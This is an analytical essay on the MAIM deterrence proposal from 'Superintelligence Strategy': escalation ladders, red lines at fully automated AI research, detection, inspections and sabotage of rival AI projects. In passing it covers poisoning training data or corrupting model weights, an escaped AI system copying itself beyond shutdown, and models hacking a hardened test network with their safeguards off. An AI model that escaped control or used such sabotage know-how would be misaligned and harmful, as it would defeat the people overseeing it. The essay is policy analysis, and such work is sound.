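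Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest tying the threats to especially risky methods. If a rival expects attacks on its fully autonomous research but not on research that people direct, it has a reason to prefer the safer kind. A rival that went ahead anyway would have to pay for protection, leaving less to spend on AI. If it hardened its project and ignored both negotiations and the intermediate attacks, other states would have ample confirmation that its intentions were hostile. They could then consider "sober next steps", a term Hendrycks and Khoja do not define.

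Covert sabotage makes it hard to send a message. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it could not identify the saboteur. This is plausible when the aim is denial, since a developer that expects its project to fail has less reason to start it. But to communicate anything, the attacker has to either let the victim discover the sabotage or privately admit to it, and the victim will then try to repair the weakness. An overt cyberattack sends a much clearer message but carries a much higher risk of retaliation.

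### A hypothetical climb

In their TIME op-ed, Hendrycks and colleagues imagined that Beijing had overtaken American AI companies and was close to a recursion. Their scenario ended with the US threatening cyberattacks. If the US carried out that threat and kept escalating, the crisis might go like this.

In January, American analysts notice that a Chinese developer has moved most of its chips from serving customers to internal research. They don't know whether people still direct that research. The developer knows, but is unaware that anyone in Washington is worried. Escalation is easy to stop at this point because the US can ask, and China can show that its researchers are in charge.

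By March, American spies report with fair confidence that Chinese AI systems are designing their successors on their own. Washington warns Beijing in private. Beijing learns from the warning that the Americans know and that it has a leak, so it tightens security. American analysts will now see less of the program at the time they most need information about it. China could still put people back in charge of the research and let inspectors confirm it, if the two governments had agreed on how to conduct inspections.

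Beijing denies everything, and in April the US begins covert sabotage. The Chinese system stops improving. American officials can't tell how much of the stall they caused, and Chinese engineers suspect their own code. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn of a situation like this, in which hidden cyberattacks lead a state to enter a confrontation unaware that an enemy has already compromised it. Beijing might refuse a deal in April that it would accept if it knew how exposed it was. The US could stop here and avoid a public crisis, but Beijing would have learned nothing about American resolve and could continue once its engineers had fixed the fault.

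By June the system is improving again. The US shuts down the main datacentre with a cyberattack and tells China it will do nothing more if the recursion ends. Both governments now know they are in a confrontation. China doesn't know what else the US has broken into, possibly including Chinese military networks, and the US doesn't know whether the project has a second site. This is probably the last good place to stop, because there may have been no deaths and China could describe the halt to its public as a technical problem. But China might instead shut down an American datacentre in return, and the US would have to decide whether to respond.

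In July the work resumes at a second datacentre, and American missiles destroy it in an attack that the whole world knows about. The US can confirm that the buildings are destroyed, but not that every copy of the model is gone. China cannot be sure that the strikes are over, and it has to judge quickly. Rendall and colleagues think the risk of miscalculation could be particularly great when leaders must decide quickly while coping with a flood of AI-generated data. To end the crisis here, the US would have to announce that its strikes were over, and China's leaders would have to accept an attack on Chinese soil that their public knew about.

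If the recursion continues despite this, the US might threaten Chinese ports or shipping. By then China knows exactly what the US wants, but neither government knows how much the other will endure. A bargain would still be possible, though much harder to reach than the one available in January, because both governments would have to convince their own people that the damage was justified.

### Who decides, how long to wait and how to come down

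"Superintelligence Strategy" does not say who should order each step. Spies can usually work under standing instructions, but only a head of government is likely to order a missile strike on a nuclear power. Covert sabotage falls somewhere between. An agency might consider it routine, while a victim who discovered it might think the rival's leader had ordered it.

RAND exercises suggest how such decisions might go in Washington. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a simulated crisis meeting in which participants had to recommend a course of action to the US president. They first learned from intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. Then a leading American company asked for government support, saying it had crossed a threshold that amounted to AGI.

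The participants' advice depended on how much time they thought was left. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those more worried about AI's danger to humanity leaned towards an understanding with China. Predd and colleagues' exercises did not test the ladder, but they give some reason to expect that the officials most eager to escalate would also be the most willing to skip the checks on escalation.

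The ladder has no timetable either. Suppose the US needs eight weeks to confirm a recursion, eight more to see whether covert sabotage has worked, and four to judge the effect of a cyberattack, for a total of 20 weeks. If the recursion would take six months, the US has about six weeks left to decide whether to use missiles. If it would take three months, it will be over while the US is still waiting for the results of its covert sabotage. Partly successful sabotage would give the US more time, but it would also make failure harder to recognise. If attacks had halved a project's speed, officials could reasonably disagree about whether to escalate.

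Mazarr argues that there is no obvious threshold for launching an attack, and fears that this could create a "hair-trigger" balance. A government that is unsure how fast a recursion will go also has a reason to skip the slower steps, which adds to this concern.

The ladder's largest gap may be the lack of a clear way to de-escalate. The nearest thing to an exit in Hendrycks and Khoja's account is for the rival to accept transparency and negotiate, but they do not say what it would get in return. In Schelling's example, a gunman's threat has to come with the promise "And if you stop I won't". That promise would be hard to verify here, because a state that stops attacking a rival's networks cannot easily prove that it has given up its hidden access to them. The rival would also want to know whether it could ever resume its research, and whether the attacker would give up its own recursion.

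Mazarr proposes a "mirror image" of MAIM, in which the US and China would formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress. He accepts that the two trust each other too little to rely on promises alone. Such a broad pledge would eliminate the escalation ladder. Supporters of MAIM could adopt a narrower version by promising not to attack any project that keeps people in charge of its research and lets the other side verify this.

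## Could a state tell in time that a rival had crossed the line?

A promise not to attack projects that keep people in charge is useful only if each side can tell who is in charge of the other's research. The threat of sabotage depends on the same knowledge, and three conditions on MIRI's checklist concern it. A rival must be unable to reach superintelligence without crossing the red line, other states must be able to detect the crossing, and everyone must know where the line is.

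In a post on X that MIRI quotes, Hendrycks gave "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research" as an example of a line. He expected such a recursion to take months and thought that rivals could notice and disrupt it. The line combines the size of the fleet with the absence of people, and the size is much easier to check. Thousands of AI agents need a lot of chips, and satellites can photograph the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment those chips require, but the photographs can't show whether a person chose the experiments the agents are running.

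Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult. One of their tables separates ordinary technical tasks from "wicked problems", which are open-ended and have no clear point at which they are solved. They class preparing cyberattacks on datacentres as a technical task, but defining thresholds and watching rival projects as wicked problems.

### How close is the line to the danger?

Abecassis objects first that a recursion might happen too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to reach superintelligence, which would leave "plenty of time to disrupt". If the projections are right, this answers the objection for a recursion that takes a year or more, but less well for one that takes three months, because spies may need much of that time to confirm what they are seeing.

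Even with a slow recursion, the line is close to what it is supposed to prevent. Abecassis describes this as a short "breakout" distance. In nuclear arms control, breakout time is how long a country would need to turn a permitted programme into enough material for a bomb. Inspectors want this time to be long so they can catch violations early. In AI, a company may use thousands of agents to write commercial software, which nobody proposes to forbid, and then switch the same agents to AI research without needing to build or buy anything new.

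A rival could also approach the line so gradually that no single step justifies a response. Strategists call this salami slicing, and Abecassis expects it in AI, as do Wildeford and Delaney. Suppose people direct 90% of a company's experiments this year, 80% next spring and 65% next autumn. A head of government would be unlikely to order an attack over any of these changes.

The word "fully" adds to the difficulty. A developer could stay on the permitted side of the line by employing a few people to approve whatever experiments its AIs proposed, even if the AIs did nearly all the thinking. Hendrycks and colleagues calculate that a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year, and a project might get much of that speedup before its last human researcher left. People who really examine each proposal slow the work down, so a developer in a hurry would plausibly remove them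 eventually, but this helps rivals only if it happens before the project becomes dangerous.

Abecassis considers moving the line back to the point where a model becomes *capable* of automated research, and finds more problems. AI capabilities tend to improve together, so a company that trains a model to program better will probably also make it better at AI research, whether or not it means to. A line drawn there would catch ordinary commercial progress, which the paper's proposal is meant to leave alone. Developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at tasks such as finding software flaws. And a model can improve a lot after its initial training, through further tuning or through software that lets it use tools and work in steps, so a test result from March may be out of date by June. A foreign government would face all of these difficulties and would also have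 to rely on spies to learn what the developers believed.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a recursion might be too close to superintelligence to serve as a line. In that case, they write, the transparency measures that MAIM encourages could help states commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins. This makes the timing objection less serious only if the transparency measures are in place first.

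### What can a rival see from outside?

The US learned of the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 from radioactive particles in the air. British and American weather aircraft collected them on special paper filters in the days and weeks after the explosion, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point. Some senior American officials still refused to believe that their monopoly was over until further intelligence persuaded them. According to the essay, there will probably be no equivalent of those filters for superintelligence. Governments are likely to recognise it slowly and after much argument, partly because it may not look the way people imagine intelligence.

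Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, thinks the paper relies too heavily on computing power, chips and datacentres to judge a rival's progress. New algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient use of data may matter just as much, and they are harder to see. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek spent considerably less on it and used much less infrastructure than American companies needed for their leading models. Its developers partly credited better algorithms. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them, as did many American developers.

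R1 shows that counting chips can lead analysts to underrate a rival. It is weaker evidence that they would miss a recursion, because thousands of AIs doing research and running experiments around the clock would need far more hardware than R1 did. But the officials found out about R1 because DeepSeek published it. If the company had kept the model for its own use, they might have found out much later.

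Arnold's other three observability problems are speed, dispersal and the side effects of spying. A laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before a rival clearly understood it. A rival would also have many laboratories to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen in the US developing frontier models, several of them at more than one site, and more in allied European countries.

Arnold expects China to have an easier time monitoring the United States than the reverse, because security at American companies is poor and Chinese counterintelligence works under fewer legal restrictions. But leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models, so American analysts can examine the finished product. They would learn less from it about how the companies did the research.

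Spying can itself cause a crisis. An agent who copies a laboratory's files to find out how advanced it is also steals its methods, and the victim can't know whether the purpose was monitoring or theft. Arnold adds that a state might spread false information to look less advanced than it is and so avoid sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative American strategy that includes concealment, to make it hard for China to judge how advanced American AI is and where to strike.

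Ordinary espionage is the best reason to think that a state could detect a recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a single unknown flaw in iPhones or in Slack, a workplace messaging service, would be enough to spy on projects at most AI companies. Unlike satellite images, researchers' messages could reveal whether people still direct the research, because those who do have to discuss it with one another. If researchers stopped arguing about what to try next, that might be a sign that they no longer direct the work. This method works best against a company that doesn't yet take the threat seriously, but MAIM is supposed to make companies and governments take it seriously.

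Hendrycks and Khoja's main answer to Arnold is that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make conflict more likely in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right, and this is a fair defence against the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not show that states can see rivals' progress well enough for MAIM to work.

### False alarms and missed warnings

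A government watching a rival can make two kinds of mistake. The examples in the table are Arnold's.

| | False alarm | Missed warning |
|---|---|---|
| The mistake | A state believes that a rival is close to superintelligence when it is not | A state fails to notice that a rival is close |
| Example | China stockpiles chips for a national cloud computing service, and the US takes this for a sprint to superintelligence | American spies fail to detect that China is using a powerful new model architecture |
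| Cost to the watching state | Retaliation, the loss of secret access that it used in the attack, and less belief in its next warning | A rival that dominates it, or an AI system that nobody controls |
| Cost to the other state | A legitimate project, and perhaps services that the public relies on | None if it keeps control of its AI, and possibly everything if it doesn't |
| Chance of recovery | Fairly good if the damage stops at machines, poor if the two states keep escalating | Perhaps none |

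Reducing missed detections usually increases false alarms, and vice versa. Suppose, as an invented example, that American analysts make 1,000 assessments of Chinese AI projects over several years, and that ten of these concern a real recursion. The analysts catch nine of the ten, but they also wrongly flag 5% of the 990 harmless cases, or about 50. Even with analysts this good, only nine of the roughly 59 alarms the president receives, or about 15%, are real.

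Whether a 15% chance is enough to act on depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If the president thinks missing a recursion would be nine times as bad as attacking a harmless project, attacking does less expected harm than holding back whenever the chance of a real recursion is above 10%. The president would therefore act on all 59 alarms and be wrong about 50 times. A stricter standard of evidence would prevent most of the mistaken attacks, but the US would miss more of the real recursions.

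The figures are arbitrary, but the problem will arise whenever recursions are rare and missing one would be catastrophic. The escalation ladder makes it less severe, because a 15% chance is enough to justify spying harder or asking Beijing for an explanation, though nowhere near enough to justify launching missiles. How much this helps depends on how much time the government thinks it has, and a government that fears its rival is making the same calculation may want to strike first.

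### Can threats win the inspections that they depend on?

Inspectors could correct many of these mistakes, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. They compare this mutual observation to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory to show they were not hiding missile deployments.

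Abecassis calls this reasoning circular, because a threat of sabotage is credible only if the state making it already has the information the threat was supposed to obtain. If the US threatens to sabotage any Chinese recursion but China believes the US could not detect one, the threat gives China no reason to admit inspectors. Without inspectors, the US remains unable to detect a recursion.

Abecassis describes a way out, which is to threaten something the US *can* find, such as datacentres with no clear connection to dangerous research, or assets unrelated to AI. Abecassis says this appears to be unprecedented and notes that states have good reason to resist blackmail. Anything a state disclosed under such pressure would also need very careful checking.

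But the problem is only partly circular. Spies will usually know something, and a developer that sees even a moderate chance of being caught has some reason to worry. The risk of false alarms could also help, because a government whose projects are harmless does not want to lose them to a rival's mistake and so has its own reason to let inspectors in. Superintelligence Strategy expects states to adopt verification partly for this reason. A state could also make the refusal of inspections its red line. The US would know if China had turned its inspectors away, even if it could not detect a recursion inside a Chinese datacentre.

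Refusal is poor evidence of guilt, though, because a government may turn inspectors away to protect military or commercial secrets. Iraq obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors for much of the 1990s, and in 2003 the US and its allies invaded to remove weapons that turned out not to exist. Making refusal the red line would answer the charge of circularity but bring back the risk of a false alarm. This red line would work much better if inspectors could check a datacentre without learning its owner's secrets.

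### Does the line have to be exact?

Hendrycks and Khoja's more general reply is that deterrence can work without precise red lines, as they think it does with cyberattacks on the US. They also point to the law, which constrains behaviour with loose terms such as "reasonable". But they think a threat to sabotage any project that reaches "AGI" would be too vague to influence anyone. States could start with an ambiguous line and clarify it through continuing talks about how they would respond to particular developments.

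American and Chinese officials could work through cases together, which answers the objection that nobody can *communicate* the line. They might agree that agents may write code for experiments that people have designed, but may not choose the experiments and train the next model from the results. They would still disagree about borderline cases, but each would know roughly what alarmed the other.

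Ambiguity helps much less with detection. When hackers black out a city, everyone can see that something has happened, and the only uncertainty is whether it is bad enough for the US to retaliate. With an intelligence recursion, the uncertainty is whether anything has happened at all. Loose legal terms also work because courts establish the facts and explain their decisions, so people learn over time what "reasonable" means. Rival intelligence agencies have no such court. An ambiguous threat may keep a cautious government well away from the line, but a bolder one may conclude that its rival does not know what to look for.

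### An earlier line

Because these problems get worse as research approaches a recursion, MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power that frontier AI requires. The US and China would then deter each other from developing advanced AI at all, rather than from one dangerous way of developing it.

An early line is easier to monitor. Factories for advanced chips are few and enormous, and Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellite imagery can easily reveal undeclared datacentres. An early line also leaves more time, since a state that broke the rule would still have to build the datacentre, fill it with chips and train its models. Computing power is also a reasonable thing to limit. The paper cites analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used for a model and its performance on standard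 tests.

If developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips, as DeepSeek did with R1, a limit that is safe one year will be too high a few years later, and the two governments will have to keep lowering it.

MIRI acknowledges that limiting the size of datacentres would delay other benefits of advanced AI, since a datacentre that could host a recursion could also serve customers or help to discover medicines. Governments would have to accept this delay before they had seen any sign of a recursion. Companies also already have the computing power to develop frontier models, and making a state give up datacentres that it already runs would be compellence, which is generally harder than deterrence. A line at the *next* large increase in computing power would avoid this problem but would allow whatever research the existing datacentres can support.

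### Had anyone crossed the line by late 2026?

By late 2026 the leading American companies were publishing much about how far AI had taken over their research. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hoped to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported that OpenAI's agents were doing about three days of work for each day that its human researchers did.

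These figures suggest that OpenAI already had something like the fleet in Hendrycks's red line, but the research was not fully automated. People at the company still set the priorities, judged the results and decided whether to continue. Agents also failed often. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) described a November update in which they completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and failed 75% of complex programming tasks related to running models.

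Google DeepMind's evidence is harder to interpret. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that some parts of the work were becoming automated while humans remained involved.

On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The company had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal (2026) explained in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that AI systems were helping researchers design models, tune their settings, generate training data and fix faults. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this process ran on its own.

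The October report and the November interview can both be accurate. AI may have helped with many parts of the work before it noticeably sped up the whole, or the situation may have changed in a few weeks. A foreign analyst would have trouble telling which. Chinese readers got the story the same day from 观点新媒体's *谷歌DeepMind：递归式自我改进推动模型能力跃升* (2026), or "Google DeepMind: Recursive self-improvement drives a leap in model capabilities". According to the article, Google would not give up human supervision entirely, but anyone who read only the headline could easily have thought that a recursion was under way.

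Owen and Bye (2026) tested full automation directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI. They asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the improvement that the human method gave, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This is one test of one method, but it measures the ability that a recursion would need most.

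So an informed observer would probably have said that nobody had crossed Hendrycks's line. But the observer would have relied mostly on what companies chose to publish, when no government was known to be threatening to sabotage them. A company that expected an attack would have a strong reason to stress how much of the work its people still did, or to publish nothing.

### What inspectors found with the doors open

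One assessment from that autumn suggests how much real inspections might settle. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, sent staff to work inside Anthropic for just over eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on tests, computing power and the use of AI. They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

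If two governments had set their red line at a doubling of the pace of research, the estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) would not have shown whether Anthropic had crossed it, even though METR had the company's cooperation and far better access than most spies could hope for. According to the assessment, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

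Anthropic also had trouble applying its own threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private one it considered it plausible that it had already passed that figure. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published this in November, more than three months later.

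Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. A Chinese inspector would ask for the same information, and Anthropic would have even more reason to refuse. This is another form of Arnold's problem with espionage, because the facts that would show whether a company had crossed a line might also help a rival catch up.

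An analyst who could test only released models would have missed much of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could support the view that progress, apart from one jump, was no faster than before. The acceleration became clear only once the comparison included models that Anthropic had kept for internal use. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, another METR study, that even the public models are becoming harder to assess.

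These results are a stronger argument against a red line based on speed than against one based on human control. METR could not measure the acceleration precisely, but inspectors with similar access could probably find out whether people were still choosing the experiments, at least while the answer was as clear as it was in 2026. It may not stay clear for long. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Anthropic's AI, Claude, leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. If that is roughly right, governments that want to use full automation as a red line have about a year to agree on a definition and find a way to check it.

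## Could sabotage stop a project, or only delay it?

A government that knows its rival has started a recursion still needs a way to end it. The fourth condition on MIRI's checklist is that the rival believes the deterrer has the technical means. A competent rival will work out how much damage an attack could do.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state seeking an AI monopoly "must assume competitors will maim their project before it nears completion". But later in the same paragraph they expect a stalemate that "postpones the emergence of superintelligence". Deterrence by denial strictly requires stopping the project, since a year's delay would still let the state get superintelligence.

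### What an attacker could aim at

The strongest part of the case for sabotage is the size of the target. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an American Manhattan Project as a desert compound that satellites could easily observe, and they say that nothing can currently protect an above-ground datacentre from hypersonic missiles. An attacker could also act more quietly by exploiting the lax security at AI companies and the fragile chip supply chains that Hendrycks and Khoja stress.

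Some of these options would be hard to recognise as attacks. A hacker or a bribed insider could poison the training data, corrupt the model's weights, or disrupt the software that handles faulty chips. Large training runs use so many chips that some are always failing, so a slightly higher failure rate might seem normal. Training results are also hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, so engineers with a disappointing model would have many innocent explanations to check before suspecting sabotage.

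### Saved copies and spare chips

Abecassis doubts that this sort of tampering would achieve much. Developers track a model's performance closely during its initial training, so they would probably notice interference before it finished. They also save copies of the model as they go and can return to the last good one.

Suppose a training run should take four months, and a saboteur starts corrupting it at the end of the second. The engineers notice three weeks later, spend another week finding the cause, and restart from a copy of the model saved before the attack. The project has lost a month. The saboteur has probably lost access and will need to find another way in to repeat the attack.

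Restoring a saved copy works only if the engineers know which copy is good. If the poisoned data went in on the first day, every saved copy contains the damage, and a cautious developer might have to start again. But the more the sabotage harms the model, the sooner someone will notice, and sabotage mild enough to escape notice may leave the rival with a model that is nearly as good. In a recursion, the AIs would be running thousands of experiments rather than a single training run, so an attacker would do better to corrupt the software they all share.

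Destroying the chips would set the developer back more than spoiling a model. Abecassis thinks this would be difficult by cyberattack, because a project may use several kinds of hardware, in several places, controlled by different organisations. Operators could stop an attack partway by turning off the power. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could rebuild a destroyed datacentre or move training to another, and that new techniques increasingly let developers spread a training run over several sites.

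In a comment on their essay, a defender of the paper agreed that attackers could not be sure of success, and that this makes MAIM less stable than MAD. But the defender thought this was not yet a problem, given the industry's "terrible security and few frontier datacenters". So this part of the disagreement is largely about timing. A project that depends on one enormous site is a good target, but each new site that could take over the work makes it a worse one.

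Attacking a datacentre doesn't destroy what the researchers have learned, either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that algorithms and chips would continue to improve under mutual sabotage, because this progress does not depend on big clusters in particular places. They conclude that deterrence might hold back the most advanced systems for a while but would probably not halt AI progress permanently. If new methods halved the computing power needed for a given model every year, a project that lost half its chips could train that model a year later as quickly as before with its remaining chips.

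### What Stuxnet did at Natanz

Hendrycks and colleagues take Stuxnet as their model for covert sabotage, but Abecassis points out that even this successful attack on Iran's enrichment plant probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have.

The number fits the records of international nuclear inspectors. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) analysed those records in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, a report for the Institute for Science and International Security, a US think tank. Natanz had a peak of 8,692 centrifuges in November 2009. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 of them, or 11.5%.

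But 11.5% is a share of the whole plant, and the worm may have reached only part of it. The clearest damage was in one section, which held 2,952 centrifuges in 18 groups. By February 2010 Iran had disconnected 11 of those groups. If all 1,000 broken machines came from this section, the worm destroyed about a third of its centrifuges. An older section of similar size showed no obvious widespread damage. Albright and colleagues suggest that the worm might not have infected that section's controls, or that the equipment there might not have matched what the worm was designed to attack. Abecassis's figure is therefore a fair measure of the harm to Iran's programme, but it probably understates how effective the worm was against the machines it could reach.

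The worm was also designed more for secrecy than for destruction. In the attack sequence that analysts understood best, it sped up the centrifuges for 15 minutes, to near the speed at which their rotors would break apart. It then returned them to normal speed and waited about 27 days before attacking in a different way, with the alarms switched off throughout. Albright and colleagues wrote that Stuxnet failed if the aim was to destroy every centrifuge, but may have succeeded for a time if the aim was to break a limited number and stay hidden.

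Even the link between Stuxnet and the broken centrifuges is an inference. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the motor controllers Stuxnet was built to attack, and they considered bad manufacturing as another explanation. Iran's centrifuges already broke at rates of up to 10% a year, so losing 1,000 in a few months was roughly equal to an extra year's breakage.

Meanwhile, the plant's output of enriched uranium rose, though it stayed far below what the centrifuges were designed to produce. In February 2011, the institute judged Stuxnet's effect "significant" but said Iran was still stockpiling, as Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reported. In a passage quoted by the Iran Times, the institute wrote that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion but "did not stop it or even delay the continued buildup" of enriched uranium.

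The same analysis also offers some support for sabotage, because Iran may have had the materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type. It had installed about 9,000 and lost perhaps 1,000 to ordinary wear, so losing another 1,000 would have left it with enough for between 1,000 and 4,000 more. Sabotage does far more harm when the owner can't replace the broken machines. Advanced AI chips are also scarce, so a state that destroyed a rival's chips and blocked its supply of new ones might come much closer to stopping the project than Stuxnet did. The US is better placed to do this to China than the reverse, since it already restricts what China can buy.

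### How much delay is enough?

A delay can still defeat a bid for monopoly if it lets another project finish first. Suppose an American project needs 12 more months of work but loses two months of progress in every four to Chinese sabotage. It runs at half speed, so it takes 24 months. A Chinese project with 18 months of work left would then finish six months before the American one instead of six months after it.

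If the US sabotages the Chinese project just as effectively, the Chinese project takes 36 months and the US finishes first again.

| Sabotage | American project finishes after | Chinese project finishes after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 18 months | US first by 6 months |
| US at half speed | 24 months | 18 months | China first by 6 months |
| Both at half speed | 24 months | 36 months | US first by 12 months |
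| US at half speed, China at three-quarters speed | 24 months | 24 months | Tie |
| US at half speed, but only from month 6 | 18 months | 18 months | Tie |

In this example, China overtakes only if sabotage cuts the American project to less than two-thirds of the Chinese project's speed, because the US has two-thirds as much work left. Sabotage that slows both projects equally can never change the order. Here it doubles the American lead from six months to 12, even though the policy is meant to protect the state that is behind. To overtake, China would need to sabotage more effectively or defend itself better, and it would need to start early. If it waited until the American project was halfway through, the same attacks would only produce a tie.

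The value of a delay also depends on what the saboteur fears. A delay that lets both countries reach superintelligence together satisfies a state that fears a monopoly, but not one that fears loss of control, because two uncontrolled superintelligences are no safer than one. For a state that fears loss of control, the value of a delay depends on how people use the extra time. *Against racing to AGI* counts the extra time in favour of deterrence, since researchers might use it to find better ways of controlling AI.

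The speed of a recursion matters too. Sabotage that halves a project's speed adds a year if a year's work is left, but only three months if the recursion needs three months. A strike that put the project's only datacentre out of use for nine months would add nine months in either case. The faster a government expects a recursion to go, the less delay it can expect from steady, covert interference, and the more tempting a single destructive attack becomes.

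### Sabotage in tabletop exercises

Abecassis has also seen mutual sabotage slow both sides in tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and AI companies as a crisis develops. In two of them, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. The situation was stable in the sense that each side slowed down but continued. Abecassis had yet to see a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development.

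Abecassis calls this "obviously a limited sample", but a bigger problem is that the organisers or rules of a tabletop exercise decide how much harm an attack does. If they assume that a cyberattack slows the other side by 20%, the players will find that cyberattacks only delay projects. The exercises are more informative about what people choose to do. The players seem to have found covert sabotage an easy decision, and to have carried on with their own projects after suffering it, which is the opposite of what MAIM requires.

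### Pulling the plug

Cutting off a datacentre's electricity would generally delay the work inside rather than stop it. Discussing a later blackout at Natanz, Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* explained that power is easy to restore, and that the lasting harm comes from centrifuges that break when they stop too suddenly. Computer chips have no rotors that could break this way, so an AI developer would generally lose the hours or days of the blackout, plus any work done since it last saved a copy.

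In October 2026, Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab published *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that American officials could not quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped human control. A foreign saboteur could ignore the legal obstacles but would still face the physical ones. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept datacentres running after they lost their grid connection. An attacker would also have to disable the backup, or keep the grid connection down until the fuel ran out.

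Colgan and colleagues also point out that running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so a dangerous system could run in places that are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than those that could have produced it. The system might also move to other computers before anyone could issue a shutdown order. This is a problem for MAIM mainly after training ends. A saboteur could attack in March, while the model exists only in one large datacentre, but by June there may be working copies in 20 ordinary buildings, some of them in other countries.

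The deadline is therefore tightest for a state worried about loss of control. A rival government can decide to switch off its own AI under pressure. But if an AI system has already escaped and copied itself elsewhere, that government and a foreign air force may both be unable to shut it down.

### AI as burglar and locksmith

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated company network it had ever built. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The first report of a model defeating a small, weakly defended network had come only in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

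Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model succeeded in all 12 of its attempts at the test. A typical success took about 15 hours and cost $168. The test network had taken five months to build, and AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

This supports the argument that AI companies are vulnerable, since skilled intrusion used to require a team of experts and now may not. But the test left out much of what a well-guarded company would have. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists AISI's caveats. No people or AI systems were watching the network and responding to the attack. The network was small, some protections were off, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also disabled the models'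 own safeguards against hacking.

Results on real software and hardware are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in one set of tests, the earlier of the two models solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for its predecessor, but none in the top category. Attacking a frontier AI project under state protection would presumably be closer in difficulty to the top category than to the easy one.

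After breaking into a developer's network, an intruder still has to do damage that the developer can't undo by restoring a saved copy. The AISI test did not measure whether an intruder could do that.

AI may also strengthen the defence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest in *Against racing to AGI* that a frontier project could use so many AIs to find and fix its own software flaws that even a major state would struggle to get in. The country with the best AI would have the best tool for this, and under MAIM it is also the country rivals most want to sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also note that cyberattacks with a very large impact have been rare, even in wars involving states that lead in cyber operations.

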